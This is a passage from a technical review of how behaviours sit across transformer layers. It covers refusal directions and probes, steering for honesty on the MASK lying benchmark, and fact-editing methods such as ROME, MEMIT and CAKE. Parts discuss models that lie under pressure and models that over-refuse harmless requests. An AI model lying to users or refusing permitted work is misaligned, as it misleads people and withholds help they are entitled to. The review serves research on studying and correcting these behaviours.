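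Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction back while the persona vector was active. This had almost no effect at layer 14 (2.6% refusals) and some effect at layer 22 (42.8%). But adding the direction at layer 14 seems to have side effects, because removing the persona vector at layer 22 brought refusals to 85.9% without that addition and only 31.9% with it. Zhong and Li acknowledge this and base their main claim on the removals.

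Refusal may also have several components, each at its own depth in the model. Arditi and colleagues claimed in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models, but Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that several directions do. Khindkar and Povarova examined two components in Gemma-2-9B, one for refusing requests for dangerous content and one for refusing questions about the model itself, such as the contents of its system prompt. At layer 20, the directions for these two components are about 75° apart.

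They measured each component's influence at three layers by how much the model's compliance, on a scale from 0 to 5, changed without it:

| Component | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Questions about the model | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first component has little influence at layer 9 and a clear influence from layer 20 onwards, while the second component's influence looks roughly constant across layers. Khindkar and Povarova take this as support for two separate mechanisms rather than two detectors that feed one shared refusal. The evidence for the first pattern is fairly good, but the second may be noise. With only 10 to 20 test prompts per category, the 95% interval for the second component's influence at layer 20 runs from −0.15 to 0.55.

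At layer 31, the dangerous-content component also affected questions about the model (0.65, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.35). Khindkar and Povarova suggest that layer 31 deals with the wording of refusals rather than the category of request. If so, the two mechanisms share at least their last stage, which weakens the case for treating them as fully separate.

They also added the dangerous-content vector at layers 20, 25, 28 and 31 to prompts the model already refused. Only the edit at layer 20 kept the text coherent at every strength they tried, so the layers that handle wording may be poor places to add the vector.

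### Readable information that the model may not use

The layer with the best probe is where a behaviour can be read most accurately, which may not be where it happens. *EmoRSS* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests with emotional wording, selects its "refusal-sensitive" layer as the one with the highest AUROC and takes the refusal direction from the same probe. This identifies a definite layer if the AUROC curve has a sharp peak, but the curve is often flat, and a few test prompts can then determine which layer scores highest. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found an AUROC of at least 0.85 for harmfulness from the early layers onwards in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, for all but the languages with the least training data. It stayed high even in conditions where the models often complied.

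High probe scores in the first few layers are especially suspect. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a probe identified which of five tasks a prompt belonged to with 80% accuracy at layer 1 and 99% by layer 6. The prompts for each task shared a template, so the opening words were mostly enough to identify the task. Probes for whether the model would wrongly refuse peaked in the middle layers. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies emotions, found that some probes peaked in very early layers but did poorly when applied to later ones. The paper suggests that these probes had picked up superficial cues such as sentence length.

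A control task helps to catch this. The researcher trains a second probe of the same kind on arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well as the real one, the score reflects the probe's power more than the layer's contents. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the method to Hewitt and Liang (2019). A control task won't reveal that harmful prompts happen to be longer than harmless ones, but matching the two sets for length and wording helps with that problem.

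Even if a probe has really found harmfulness, it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 reached an AUROC of 0.946 for harmfulness. With the model and prompt fixed, executing or skipping one particular later layer changed whether the model refused in some cases, although the probe strongly identified the prompt as harmful both times. Harmfulness can therefore be readable at layer 16 without determining whether the model refuses, but these individual cases don't establish how often a single layer is decisive.

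Kompella and Mahajan found the same gap in Sarvam. Their refusal direction cleanly separated refusals from compliant answers, yet adding it to the residual stream produced a refusal in at most one of five trials. The harm axis separated the same runs only weakly, but adding it did produce refusals.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) trained probes on what attention and MLPs each add to the residual stream. Harmfulness was readable in the outputs of both, but only attention, mostly in early layers, made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the stream itself. The MLPs' outputs repeated information already in the stream. For refusal, the strongest contributions came from late MLPs.

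A low probe score doesn't prove that the information is absent either. In Sarvam, the score of a probe for the prompt's language fell from 99.6% at layer 1 to 40% at layer 11, then returned to 96% by layer 18. The information must still have been present in between, since the late layers could only get it from earlier ones. It may have been held at other tokens, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

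### Three stages and one window

"Refusal" covers at least three things: detecting that a request is harmful, deciding not to answer it, and wording the reply. If they peak at different depths, a single window over the layers can't match all of them. The peaks found so far compare as follows, with layers also given as a share of each model's depth:

| What peaks | Model | Layer | Share of depth |
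|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals from adding the harmfulness vector (Zhao and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 9 | 28% |
| Refusals from adding the refusal vector (Zhao and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 11 | 34% |
| Overlap of the two directions (Chua and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | about 12 | 38% |
| Influence of the dangerous-content component (Khindkar and Povarova) | Gemma-2-9B | 20, of three tested | 48% |
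| Separation along the harm axis (Kompella and Mahajan) | Sarvam-30B | 9 | 50% |
| Length of the change that accompanies refusal (Kompella and Mahajan) | Sarvam-30B | 18 | 100% |

Most of the peaks lie between a quarter and a half of the way up the stack, and weight transplants in *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also point to a middle region, layers 8 to 11. These results give some loose support to a window below or around the middle, but the rows report different measurements from different models.

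Detection and decision may be close enough for one edit to cover both. In Llama-3-8B, a bell curve centred on layer 10 with a width of 4 would have 97% of its full strength at both layer 9 and layer 11. Wording is harder to include. In Sarvam, which has 19 layers, the proportional width is 2.4, and a curve centred on layer 9 has less than 0.1% of its full strength at layer 18. Moving the centre halfway, to 13.5, gives layers 9 and 18 about 17% each, but puts most of the edit on layers 12 to 15, where neither measure peaks and adding the harm vector had already lost much of its effect.

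A wider window wouldn't solve the problem for steering with one shared vector, because the harm axis and the change that accompanies refusal are nearly at right angles. A vector along one hardly moves the residual stream along the other, whatever the depth profile. In a weight edit, Δₗ can point in a different direction at each layer, but the edit's profile would then need two peaks.

An edit may not have to target every stage, though. If detecting harm leads to the decision to refuse, and that decision leads to the wording, a change at the first stage can affect the later ones. This seems to have happened in Sarvam, where adding the harm vector at layer 8 on every step produced refusals in 93% of cases without any edit to the late layers. But such an edit may also change what the model treats as harmful. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the harmfulness vector changed the models' answers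 to direct questions about harm, while the refusal vector mostly didn't. Editing the decision rather than the detection of harm would therefore be a better way to make a model decline harmless requests, such as those for legal advice.

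## Steering experiments: smooth, uniform and single-layer strengths compared

The direct way to test whether one depth profile works better than another is to steer a model with each and measure what it does. Probes can suggest where to centre an edit, but they don't provide this comparison. Góral and colleagues tested steering for honesty, comparing their profile first with single-layer steering and then with three other profiles at an equal budget.

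### Measuring honesty with MASK

The experiments used MASK, a benchmark of over 1,500 examples that Ren and colleagues published in 2025. MASK separates lying from being wrong by comparing a model's answers to two prompts, one that pressures it to state a falsehood and a neutral one that asks what it believes. The model counts as honest if the two answers agree. For example, a pressure prompt might request a travel advert that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A model that writes the advert but answers "Paris" to the neutral prompt has lied, while one that puts the tower in Rome both times is wrong but honest.

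Góral and colleagues found the steering vectors by running each model on pairs of prompts, one designed to elicit honest behaviour and the other dishonest behaviour. They recorded the residual stream at the last token and, at each layer, subtracted one vector of each pair from the other. They then took the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average difference first, which would discard any shift that all the pairs share. They don't specify whether they skipped that step.

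The result is a direction dₗ of length 1 for each layer. The push at layer l is wₗdₗ, where wₗ comes from the Gaussian formula in the first section.

The experiments covered seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A quarter of MASK was used to search for the best settings. Each method had two settings to tune: the layer and strength for single-layer steering, and the centre μ and width σ for the Gaussian. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B judged the answers.

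### The scores

The paper's text gives exact honesty scores, in per cent, for four of the seven models:

| Model | No steering | Tuned single layer | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | not stated | 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

The Gaussian's gains of 6.7 to 17.2 points over no steering are too large to be due to chance. With 1,500 examples and scores near 25%, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 1.6 points.

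The single-layer losses on the Qwen models, 2.6 and 2.5 points, are less certain. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) found that changing only the random seed for text generation moved its edited models' scores on another honesty benchmark by 0.8 to 4.6 points. Single-layer steering may therefore have had no effect on the Qwen models.

It is still odd that a tuned setting didn't beat no steering. The tuning quarter has only about 375 examples, so each score has a standard error of around 2.2 points, and choosing the best of many noisy scores favours lucky settings. The same applies to the Gaussian. The final scores also cover all of MASK, including the quarter used for tuning, but this matters little, because inflating the score on that quarter by 4 points would raise the overall score by only 1.

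It is unclear in how many models the Gaussian did better. According to the abstract, it beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven models, and Góral and colleagues repeat this in the version on the ICLR conference site. But according to the conclusion, it beat single-layer steering in only five of seven. If the conclusion is right, there is a second exception besides Mistral.

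The Gaussian and single-layer methods also differed in total strength. The formula limits the Gaussian's push to 1 at any layer, but the pushes sum to about 2.5σ and their squares to about 1.8σ, where σ is the width in layers. The best single-layer setting for Llama-3.1-8B was layer 10 with strength 2, which gives a square of 4. Any Gaussian wider than about 2.3 layers has a larger sum of squares. The introduction mentions an amplitude that could correct for this, but the formula has none and the search covers only centre and width. Part of the Gaussian's lead may therefore come from a stronger total push. That would still be a practical advantage, since the search could have selected a stronger single-layer push if one had worked better.

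Steering several layers at once also protects against choosing a bad layer. *TopoSteer* (2026) found that steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at early layers had almost no effect, that steering at layer 15 helped, and that steering at some other layers made performance worse. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the best layer varies by concept and that success depends on the combination of layer and strength. A profile that covers ten layers is likely to include a useful one.

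### The equal-budget comparison

Góral and colleagues compared the Gaussian with three other ways of distributing the same total steering strength across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B: random shares, equal shares, and a box centred on the best single layer. The Gaussian performed best in both models. The paper shows these scores only in a chart.

As the first section noted, the paper describes its budget only in words, so the strength of the uniform profile is uncertain.

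The other profiles also seem to have had less tuning than the Gaussian. Góral and colleagues describe no search for the width of the box or for the total strength that suits a uniform profile. If they took the total strength from the tuned Gaussian, they tested the other profiles at the strength that worked best for the Gaussian. For example, if honesty under a uniform profile peaked at a total strength of 6 and then fell as the text degraded, a test at 10 would make the profile look worse than it is.

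Another problem is that the Gaussian and the box may have been centred on different layers. The paper's method section puts the Gaussian's centre at half the model's depth, which is layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, but the tuning section describes a search for the centre and doesn't list the layers it selected. The box was centred on the best single layer, which was layer 10 in Llama. If the Gaussian stayed at layer 16, the two profiles differed in location as well as shape. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the box was centred on a layer where steering had scored lower than no steering.

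Half the depth may not be the best centre for honesty steering. Layer 10 is 31% of the way up Llama-3.1-8B, and *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* shows honest and dishonest activations clearly separated about a third of the way up Llama-3.3-70B, at layer 26 of 80. Related experiments in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the 70B model's MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, using three methods that differ in how they treat individual tokens. The simplest, which adds a fixed vector to every token's activations, reached 77.1%.

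As the first section noted, pushes of equal size can differ in size relative to the stream. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) corrects for this by making each push a fixed fraction of the stream's length. Góral and colleagues' formula has no such scaling. If the stream grows with depth in their models, as it did in the one Deng measured, their uniform profile pushes hardest relative to the stream at the first layers, which could partly explain its poor results.

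Scaling edits by the length of the residual stream can also fail. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) examines a 2-billion-parameter model in which this length jumps from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24. The same coefficient therefore produced an edit about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the paper attributes a collapse in coherence there to this difference.

Another option is to compare the profiles at strengths that do equal damage to the model's output. *Steering by Influence* proposes comparing steering methods at equal perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, or at equal general ability. Góral and colleagues report neither, so one profile could have increased honesty while doing more damage than the others to the rest of the model's output.

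They acknowledge that they relied on one main benchmark and one judge. They also ran the judge at temperature 1.0, which makes its verdicts somewhat random, so it could score the same answer differently on a second run.

### How pushes at different layers combine

What a late layer receives depends on all the pushes before it. Take the 32-layer example from the first section, with a Gaussian of centre 16 and width 4 and a uniform profile with the same plain sum of about 10. If all the vectors pointed the same way and no layer cancelled anything, the total push in the stream would grow as follows:

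| Total push by the end of | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Layer 16 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Layer 24 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| Layer 32 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The Gaussian profile barely steers the early layers but still applies nearly all of its steering before the last eight layers. The uniform profile applies a quarter of its steering in those eight layers, where few layers remain to act on it.

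Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that vectors computed on an unsteered model ignore how pushes build up across layers. Suppose the honest and dishonest averages differ by 1 at layers 12 and 13, and a push of 1 at layer 12 carries over in full. A second push of 1 at layer 13 then overshoots the honest average by 1. A method they credit to Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) avoids this by applying the push at one layer before computing the vector for the next, so layer 13 would get no push in this example. The strength of the push at each layer then depends partly on how the model responds to earlier pushes. A bell curve tuned on uncorrected vectors may partly be compensating for overshoot.

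In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) measured how steering at several layers combines. They steered Llama-3-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B at up to five layers at once on yes/no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness. The effective layers were in a narrow middle band. In Llama, the vectors for layers 13 to 19 had an average cosine similarity of 0.65, so seven vectors of length 1, one per layer, would add up to a length of about 5.9, compared with 7 if they all pointed in the same direction.

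The experiments also included a search for the best three layers for each question. In a third of cases for Llama, one of the chosen layers was among the model's bottom three, and it added only 0.02 percentage points. When the third layer came from the middle band instead, it added 8.0 points. For these traits, then, a uniform profile would waste the part of its budget assigned to the first few layers.

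Too much steering in the middle band can make the target answer less likely, though. For questions about whether the model has conscious experience, unsteered Llama gave the target answer a probability of 81.7%. Steering the single layer with the largest average effect raised this to 89.2%. Steering the best two layers gave 88.7%, and the best three only 73.6%, lower than without steering. Each layer was steered at full strength, so three layers had three times the total strength of one.

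Nelwan and Wicaksono attribute such failures to the direction of the steering. With the set of layers fixed, steering tended to help when the target answer was "Yes" and to hurt when it was "No". They infer that the vectors partly encode a bias towards the literal word "Yes". A depth profile could therefore score well on such a benchmark by making the model more likely to answer "Yes", with little effect on the trait itself.

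### Other comparisons, and the lack of a replication

No independent team seems to have repeated the equal-budget comparison on MASK. The most similar experiments use different methods, and most have their own weaknesses.

*Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (Zhao, 2026) compared depth-weighted steering with single-layer steering in two small Qwen models. Zhao ran a description of a concise persona through the model and used the middle layer's activation as the steering vector. The single-layer version added the vector at that layer with full strength. The depth-weighted version divided the same total strength among later layers, using weights that sum to 1.

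The main comparison uses 105 pairs of answers from 35 prompts, each run with three random seeds, so the pairs are not all independent observations. Depth weighting shortened the answers by 18.6 characters more than single-layer steering did (p = 0.003), from a baseline of about 199 characters. It also brought the residual stream slightly closer to the target concepts, raising cosine similarity by 0.001 to 0.002.

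Depth weighting has an effect similar to a modest increase in steering strength. In Zhao's test of different strengths, raising single-layer steering from 0.7 to 1.0 shortened the average answer from 185 characters to 145. At that rate, raising it to about 0.85 would match the gain from depth weighting. Shorter answers are also not necessarily more concise, since answers shrank to 42 characters at strength 1.5, where the text had broken down.

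Spreading the push over several layers plausibly helps here, because a single push faded with depth and later pushes would reinforce it. The change in the residual stream had a cosine of 0.62 with the persona vector at layer 12 but only 0.18 at layer 23, much as the harm vector lost its effect in Sarvam. But the experiment does not support any particular shape for the depth weights, because Zhao left them untrained in the main comparison and did not test them against a uniform or box profile.

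An unreviewed model card by the user NiklasTUM, *qwen3.6 27b honesty steering neutral band c8*, compares two versions of a weight edit. The edit adds 8 times the difference between the weights of an honest and a dishonest fine-tune. The uniform version applies this strength in all 64 layers, while the windowed version applies it in the middle 32 layers and reduces it to 15% in the rest. When a prompt told the model to conceal information, the model scored 82.8 out of 100 for honesty with the windowed edit and 75.9 with the uniform one.

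The uniform edit had about 1.7 times the windowed edit's total strength by plain sum and twice by sum of squares, so total strength could explain the difference that the card attributes to the depth profile. The uniform edit also produced more answers of three words or fewer (21 out of 112, against 13), which suggests it was too strong. A uniform edit would have matched the windowed one at strength 4.6 by plain sum or 5.7 by sum of squares, but the card gives no results for either strength.

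Kunda and colleagues found that steering at every layer helped in some models but not in others. They also measured how widely the strength of their vectors was spread across layers. In Qwen, the vectors for sophisticated language were concentrated in fewer layers than those for the other two behaviours, while in Gemma the spread was similar for all three. A width tuned for one behaviour or model may therefore work poorly for another.

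### Why a winning bell curve is weak evidence of location

A Gaussian profile can outperform a uniform one even if every layer matters equally for the behaviour. Suppose each unit of steering strength adds 1 point to an honesty score at any layer, but in the first eight and last eight layers of a 32-layer model it also garbles the text, which takes off 1.5 points. With a total strength of 10, the example Gaussian would gain about 9.3 points and the uniform profile only 2.5. The Gaussian gains more because it puts little strength in the layers where steering does damage, not because honesty is located in the middle layers.

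A smooth curve can also work best on average when no single prompt's response varies smoothly across layers. In Nelwan and Wicaksono's experiments, the best layers varied from question to question. For every trait in both models, steering at a question's own best layers worked better than steering at the best layers for another question with the same target answer. If half of all questions responded only at layer 13 and the other half only at layer 19, the example Gaussian would affect every question, because it gives both layers about 75% of its full strength. Single-layer steering would affect only half of them. Tuning could then centre the curve on layer 16, even though no question responds to steering there.

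Góral and colleagues' results support trying a bell curve over the middle layers first when steering models of this size for honesty, although a tuned single layer did better in Mistral. An experimenter could test whether the peak is specific to honesty by keeping the curve's width and total strength fixed, moving its centre through the layers, and repeating the test with vectors for unrelated traits. If all the traits peaked at the same depth, the peak would reflect how responsive the model is to steering in general. If honesty had its own peak, that would be better evidence that the relevant depth depends on the behaviour, though it would still not show which layers normally determine whether the model lies.

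## Editing facts: one layer, several layers, weighted layers

Facts allow a stricter test of localisation than honesty does, because an edit to a fact either changes the model's answer or doesn't. For example, an experimenter can try to make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by applying the same edit to each layer in turn, and see at which layers it works. Many fact-editing methods also start by measuring which layers carry the fact, so researchers can test whether this measurement predicts which layers are good to edit.

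### Causal tracing

The usual measurement is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It compares three runs of a model on the same prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

In the first run, the model reads the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves the output of every layer at every token.

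In the second run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer identify the building. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

The third run begins with the same noise, but the researcher replaces the noisy vector at one token and one layer with the saved one, then lets the remaining layers run. If the probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.4, the tracing effect is 0.399, or 43% of the probability that the noise removed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the information passes through the model. On average, the MLPs with the largest effects are in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

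Restoring one layer usually has only a small effect, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers together, which blurs the map. This window can also distort the results near the ends of the stack. With a window of ten, the score for layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, while the score for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, which gives layer 5 an advantage over the layers before it. Hase and colleagues found that many peaks moved towards the first and last layers when they narrowed the window.

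Causal tracing also doesn't measure storage directly. Each layer builds on the ones before it, so restoring the MLP's output at layer 10 can bring back the answer even if layer 10's own weights contributed little of the fact.

### ROME's edit to one layer

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to apply ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP. ROME treats this matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is W's input vector at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower", and the value is the output Wk.

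To make the model answer "Rome", ROME first uses gradient steps to find a new output v\* at that token which makes "Rome" likely. It then changes W so that the old key gives the new value:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)aᵀ, with a = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is the rank-one edit from the first section, with b = v\* − Wk. The denominator makes a·k equal to 1, so W′k = Wk + (v\* − Wk) = v\*.

The matrix C, the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of text, reduces the edit's effect on other inputs by making the edit rely most on the parts of the key that are unusual in ordinary text. Suppose the key is (1, 1), and the first component of keys is usually larger than the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then a = (0.2, 0.8), and an unrelated input of (1, 0) receives 20% of the change. Without C, a would be (0.5, 0.5), and the same input would receive 50%.

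### MEMIT's division over several layers

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, can insert thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. It first calculates the change needed in the output of L, the last layer in the range. It then edits the layers in order, giving layer l the share R/(L − l + 1), where R is the change still needed after the earlier edits.

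With five layers, the fractions are 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, each applied to what remains after the previous edits. If the first edit achieves its 20%, the second layer receives a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is also 20%. In the same way, all five layers end up with equal shares.

The shares are equal only if each edit achieves exactly what MEMIT assigns to it. The table gives the share assigned to each layer, as a percentage of the original R, in three cases:

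| Layer in the range | Edits achieve their full share | Edits achieve half | Edits achieve one and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 20 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Third | 20 | 26.3 | 14.6 |
| Fourth | 20 | 32.8 | 10.9 |
| Fifth | 20 | 49.2 | 5.5 |

If edits fall short of the assigned change, the profile rises steadily with depth, and about a quarter of the change is still missing at the end. If they overshoot, the profile falls with depth. A uniform rule can therefore produce quite different profiles. Liu and Zhang measured the gap between the assigned and achieved change over 100 edits to GPT-2 XL and found that it accumulated from layer to layer, fastest under MEMIT.

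Even when the shares are equal, MEMIT's profile over the whole model is a box.

### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

Hase and colleagues tested the assumption behind this use of tracing on GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false alternative, supplied 652 facts that the model already knew. They traced each fact, then used ROME to insert the false alternative at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28.

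The main measure of success was the rewrite score, which is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. If editing works best where the model stores a fact, facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite there.

Facts with larger tracing effects at a layer were not easier to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default layer in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effects at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but methods that edit layers 4 to 9 could change them.

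Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this by only 0.1 percentage points. They conclude that the choice of layer matters far more than the tracing effect.

The 94.7% seems to come mostly from the last layer, layer 28. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other tested layer. The prediction errors Hase and colleagues report imply that the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.32, close to the 0.31 they would have if layer 28 scored 0 and the other eight layers all scored 1. The result therefore gives good reason not to edit the last layer, but little reason to prefer layer 6 to layer 13.

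High scores also leave little for tracing to predict. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, so success hardly differed between facts. Testing whether the edit carries over to paraphrases of the prompt is fairer, because success there varied more within each layer. On that test, the choice of layer no longer explained most of the variance, only 27.9%, and tracing added just 2.4 points.

Other tests also found only a weak link between tracing effects and edit success. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset called ZsRE, and with a different localisation method that sets activations to zero. They also tested the objection that a fact might be spread so widely that any edit changes part of it. For the 74 facts with tracing effects concentrated in a few layers, tracing improved the prediction of ROME's rewrite scores by only 0.2 points.

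### When tracing and success are related

Inserting a false fact is a different task from restoring a true one, which is what causal tracing does. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, some of them closer to tracing. They ran each task with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning, one on a single layer and one on five layers. The table uses their example of a university in Madrid, and gives the largest improvement that tracing made to the prediction for any of the four methods:

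| Task | What the edit tries to do | Most that tracing adds, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

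Fact forcing is the only task with a clear positive relationship, which holds mainly for fine-tuning. Tracing added 2.7 points for fine-tuning one layer and 3.2 for five, but only 0.3 for ROME and 0.9 for MEMIT. In the other tasks, changing the target answer, or lowering its probability instead of raising it, made little difference. Hase and colleagues infer that the noisy input creates the relationship in fact forcing.

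This makes sense if an edit normally doesn't need to change the stored fact. When noise is added to the subject, the model lacks the information that tracing restores, so the edit has to supply it. When the subject is intact, the edit can add a new answer at some other layer, strongly enough to outweigh the old one. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store any given fact and that some of them happen to do so. They admit that this is puzzling, since rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it. Part of the explanation may be that later layers can read a new answer from the residual stream whichever earlier layer added it.

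Tracing was more useful for choosing which token to edit. ROME works better on average when it edits the representation at the subject's last token, as tracing suggested.

### One fixed layer for every fact

If tracing can't identify the best layer for each fact, an editor could look for one layer that works for all of them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested this by editing facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using a more stable version of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the "golden layer", the single layer that worked best across a dataset.

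In most cases, editing every fact at the golden layer worked nearly as well as editing each fact at its own best layer. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, for example, rewrite accuracy was 0.987 with the golden layer and 1.000 with the best layer for each fact. The comparison favours individual layers, since picking the best of dozens of results for each fact can never do worse than using one fixed layer.

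WikiBio, a dataset for editing biographical text, was the main exception:

| Model | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

In both models, switching from the best fixed layer to the traced layer lowered accuracy about twice as much as switching from individual layers to a fixed one. Llama-2-7B fit this pattern, with an accuracy of 0.991 for the fixed layer and 1.000 for individual layers.

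WikiBio may differ because its texts are long. Rewrite accuracy is the share of the target's tokens that the model predicts correctly, so a long text can be partly right, and edits at some layers can score higher than edits at others. Short answers allow fewer intermediate scores, and edits at many layers can score nearly 1.

Editing the "golden layer" often seems to work only slightly better than editing other layers. Datta and colleagues used about a tenth of each dataset to choose a layer and tested it on the rest. For Gemma on CounterFact, layer 8 was best on the small sample and layer 35 was best on the remaining facts, but their scores were close, at 0.994 and 1.000. For Llama-2 on ZsRE, three random layers averaged 0.958 and the best fixed layer scored 0.967. The choice mattered more in GPT-2 XL, where random layers averaged 0.854 and the best layer scored 0.999.

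The best layer also depends on the goal of the edit. These are the best fixed layers on ZsRE, counting from 0:

| Goal | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the new answer | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Give it to a rephrased question | 17 | 6 | 40 |
| Leave unrelated answers alone | 47 | 3 | 11 |
| Answer related questions consistently | 29 | 12 | 22 |

Edits to layer 47, the last layer of GPT-2 XL, may leave unrelated answers unchanged only because they have little effect, as ROME's failure at the last layer of GPT-J suggests. But the goals also conflict elsewhere. Hase and colleagues found that edits to later layers generally did less damage to other things the model knew about the subject, whereas edits to earlier layers tended to do better on their other measures. A bell curve centred on the best layer for rewriting a fact might therefore be in the wrong place for limiting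 side effects.

Datta and colleagues also propose a faster way to choose a layer. For each layer, they calculate how its weights would need to change to make the old answer more likely, and how to make the new one more likely. They take the dot product of these two gradients for each fact in a sample, exclude outliers, and choose the layer with the highest total. The method ran 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. On WikiBio with GPT-2 XL it scored 0.748, better than tracing's 0.689 but below the best fixed layer's 0.826.

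### CAKE's weighted layers

Liu and Zhang's method, CAKE, uses tracing to weight layers instead of choosing one. Its edits build on AlphaEdit, Fang and colleagues' version of MEMIT, which is meant to protect existing knowledge. AlphaEdit estimates which directions the keys of ordinary facts occupy, then removes those directions from the edit. For example, if keys had two components and existing facts used only the first, AlphaEdit would make the edit respond only to the second. A new key of (0.8, 0.6) would trigger the edit through the 0.6 alone, and an existing key of (1, 0) wouldn't trigger it.

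AlphaEdit divides the change equally over its range of layers, as MEMIT does. CAKE replaces the equal shares with weights calculated from each layer's average tracing effect, sₗ:

wₗ = exp(sₗ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

The sum covers only the layers in the range, layers 4 to 8 in Llama-3-8B. The setting τ controls how much differences between scores matter. A very small τ puts the whole edit on the layer with the highest score, as in ROME. A very large τ gives every layer the same weight, as in MEMIT. CAKE then edits the layers in order, as MEMIT does, giving each one its share of the remaining weight.

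Liu and Zhang give example scores of 0.088, 0.090, 0.092, 0.094 and 0.095 for layers 13 to 17. The formula turns these into the following weights, in per cent:

| τ | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 25.8 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 19.8 | 24.1 | 26.7 |
| 0.1 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 20.6 |
| Very large | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

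Liu and Zhang use τ = 0.1 in their experiments. They write that less critical layers get weights near zero at this setting, but for these scores the formula gives almost uniform weights. The scores are also averages over 1,000 prompts, so CAKE uses the same weights for every fact in a given model, although they present it as adapting to individual facts.

They compared CAKE with AlphaEdit and with a variant called BLUE, by Li and colleagues (2025), which edits only the first and last layers of the range. (One of their appendices instead describes BLUE's layers as near the top and bottom of the whole network.) Each method made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives generalisation, the percentage of rephrased prompts for which the edit succeeded:

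| Model and dataset | Equal shares (AlphaEdit) | First and last layers (BLUE) | CAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 86.3 | 97.6 | 97.9 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 96.4 | 97.7 | 98.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 94.3 | 92.1 | 95.9 |
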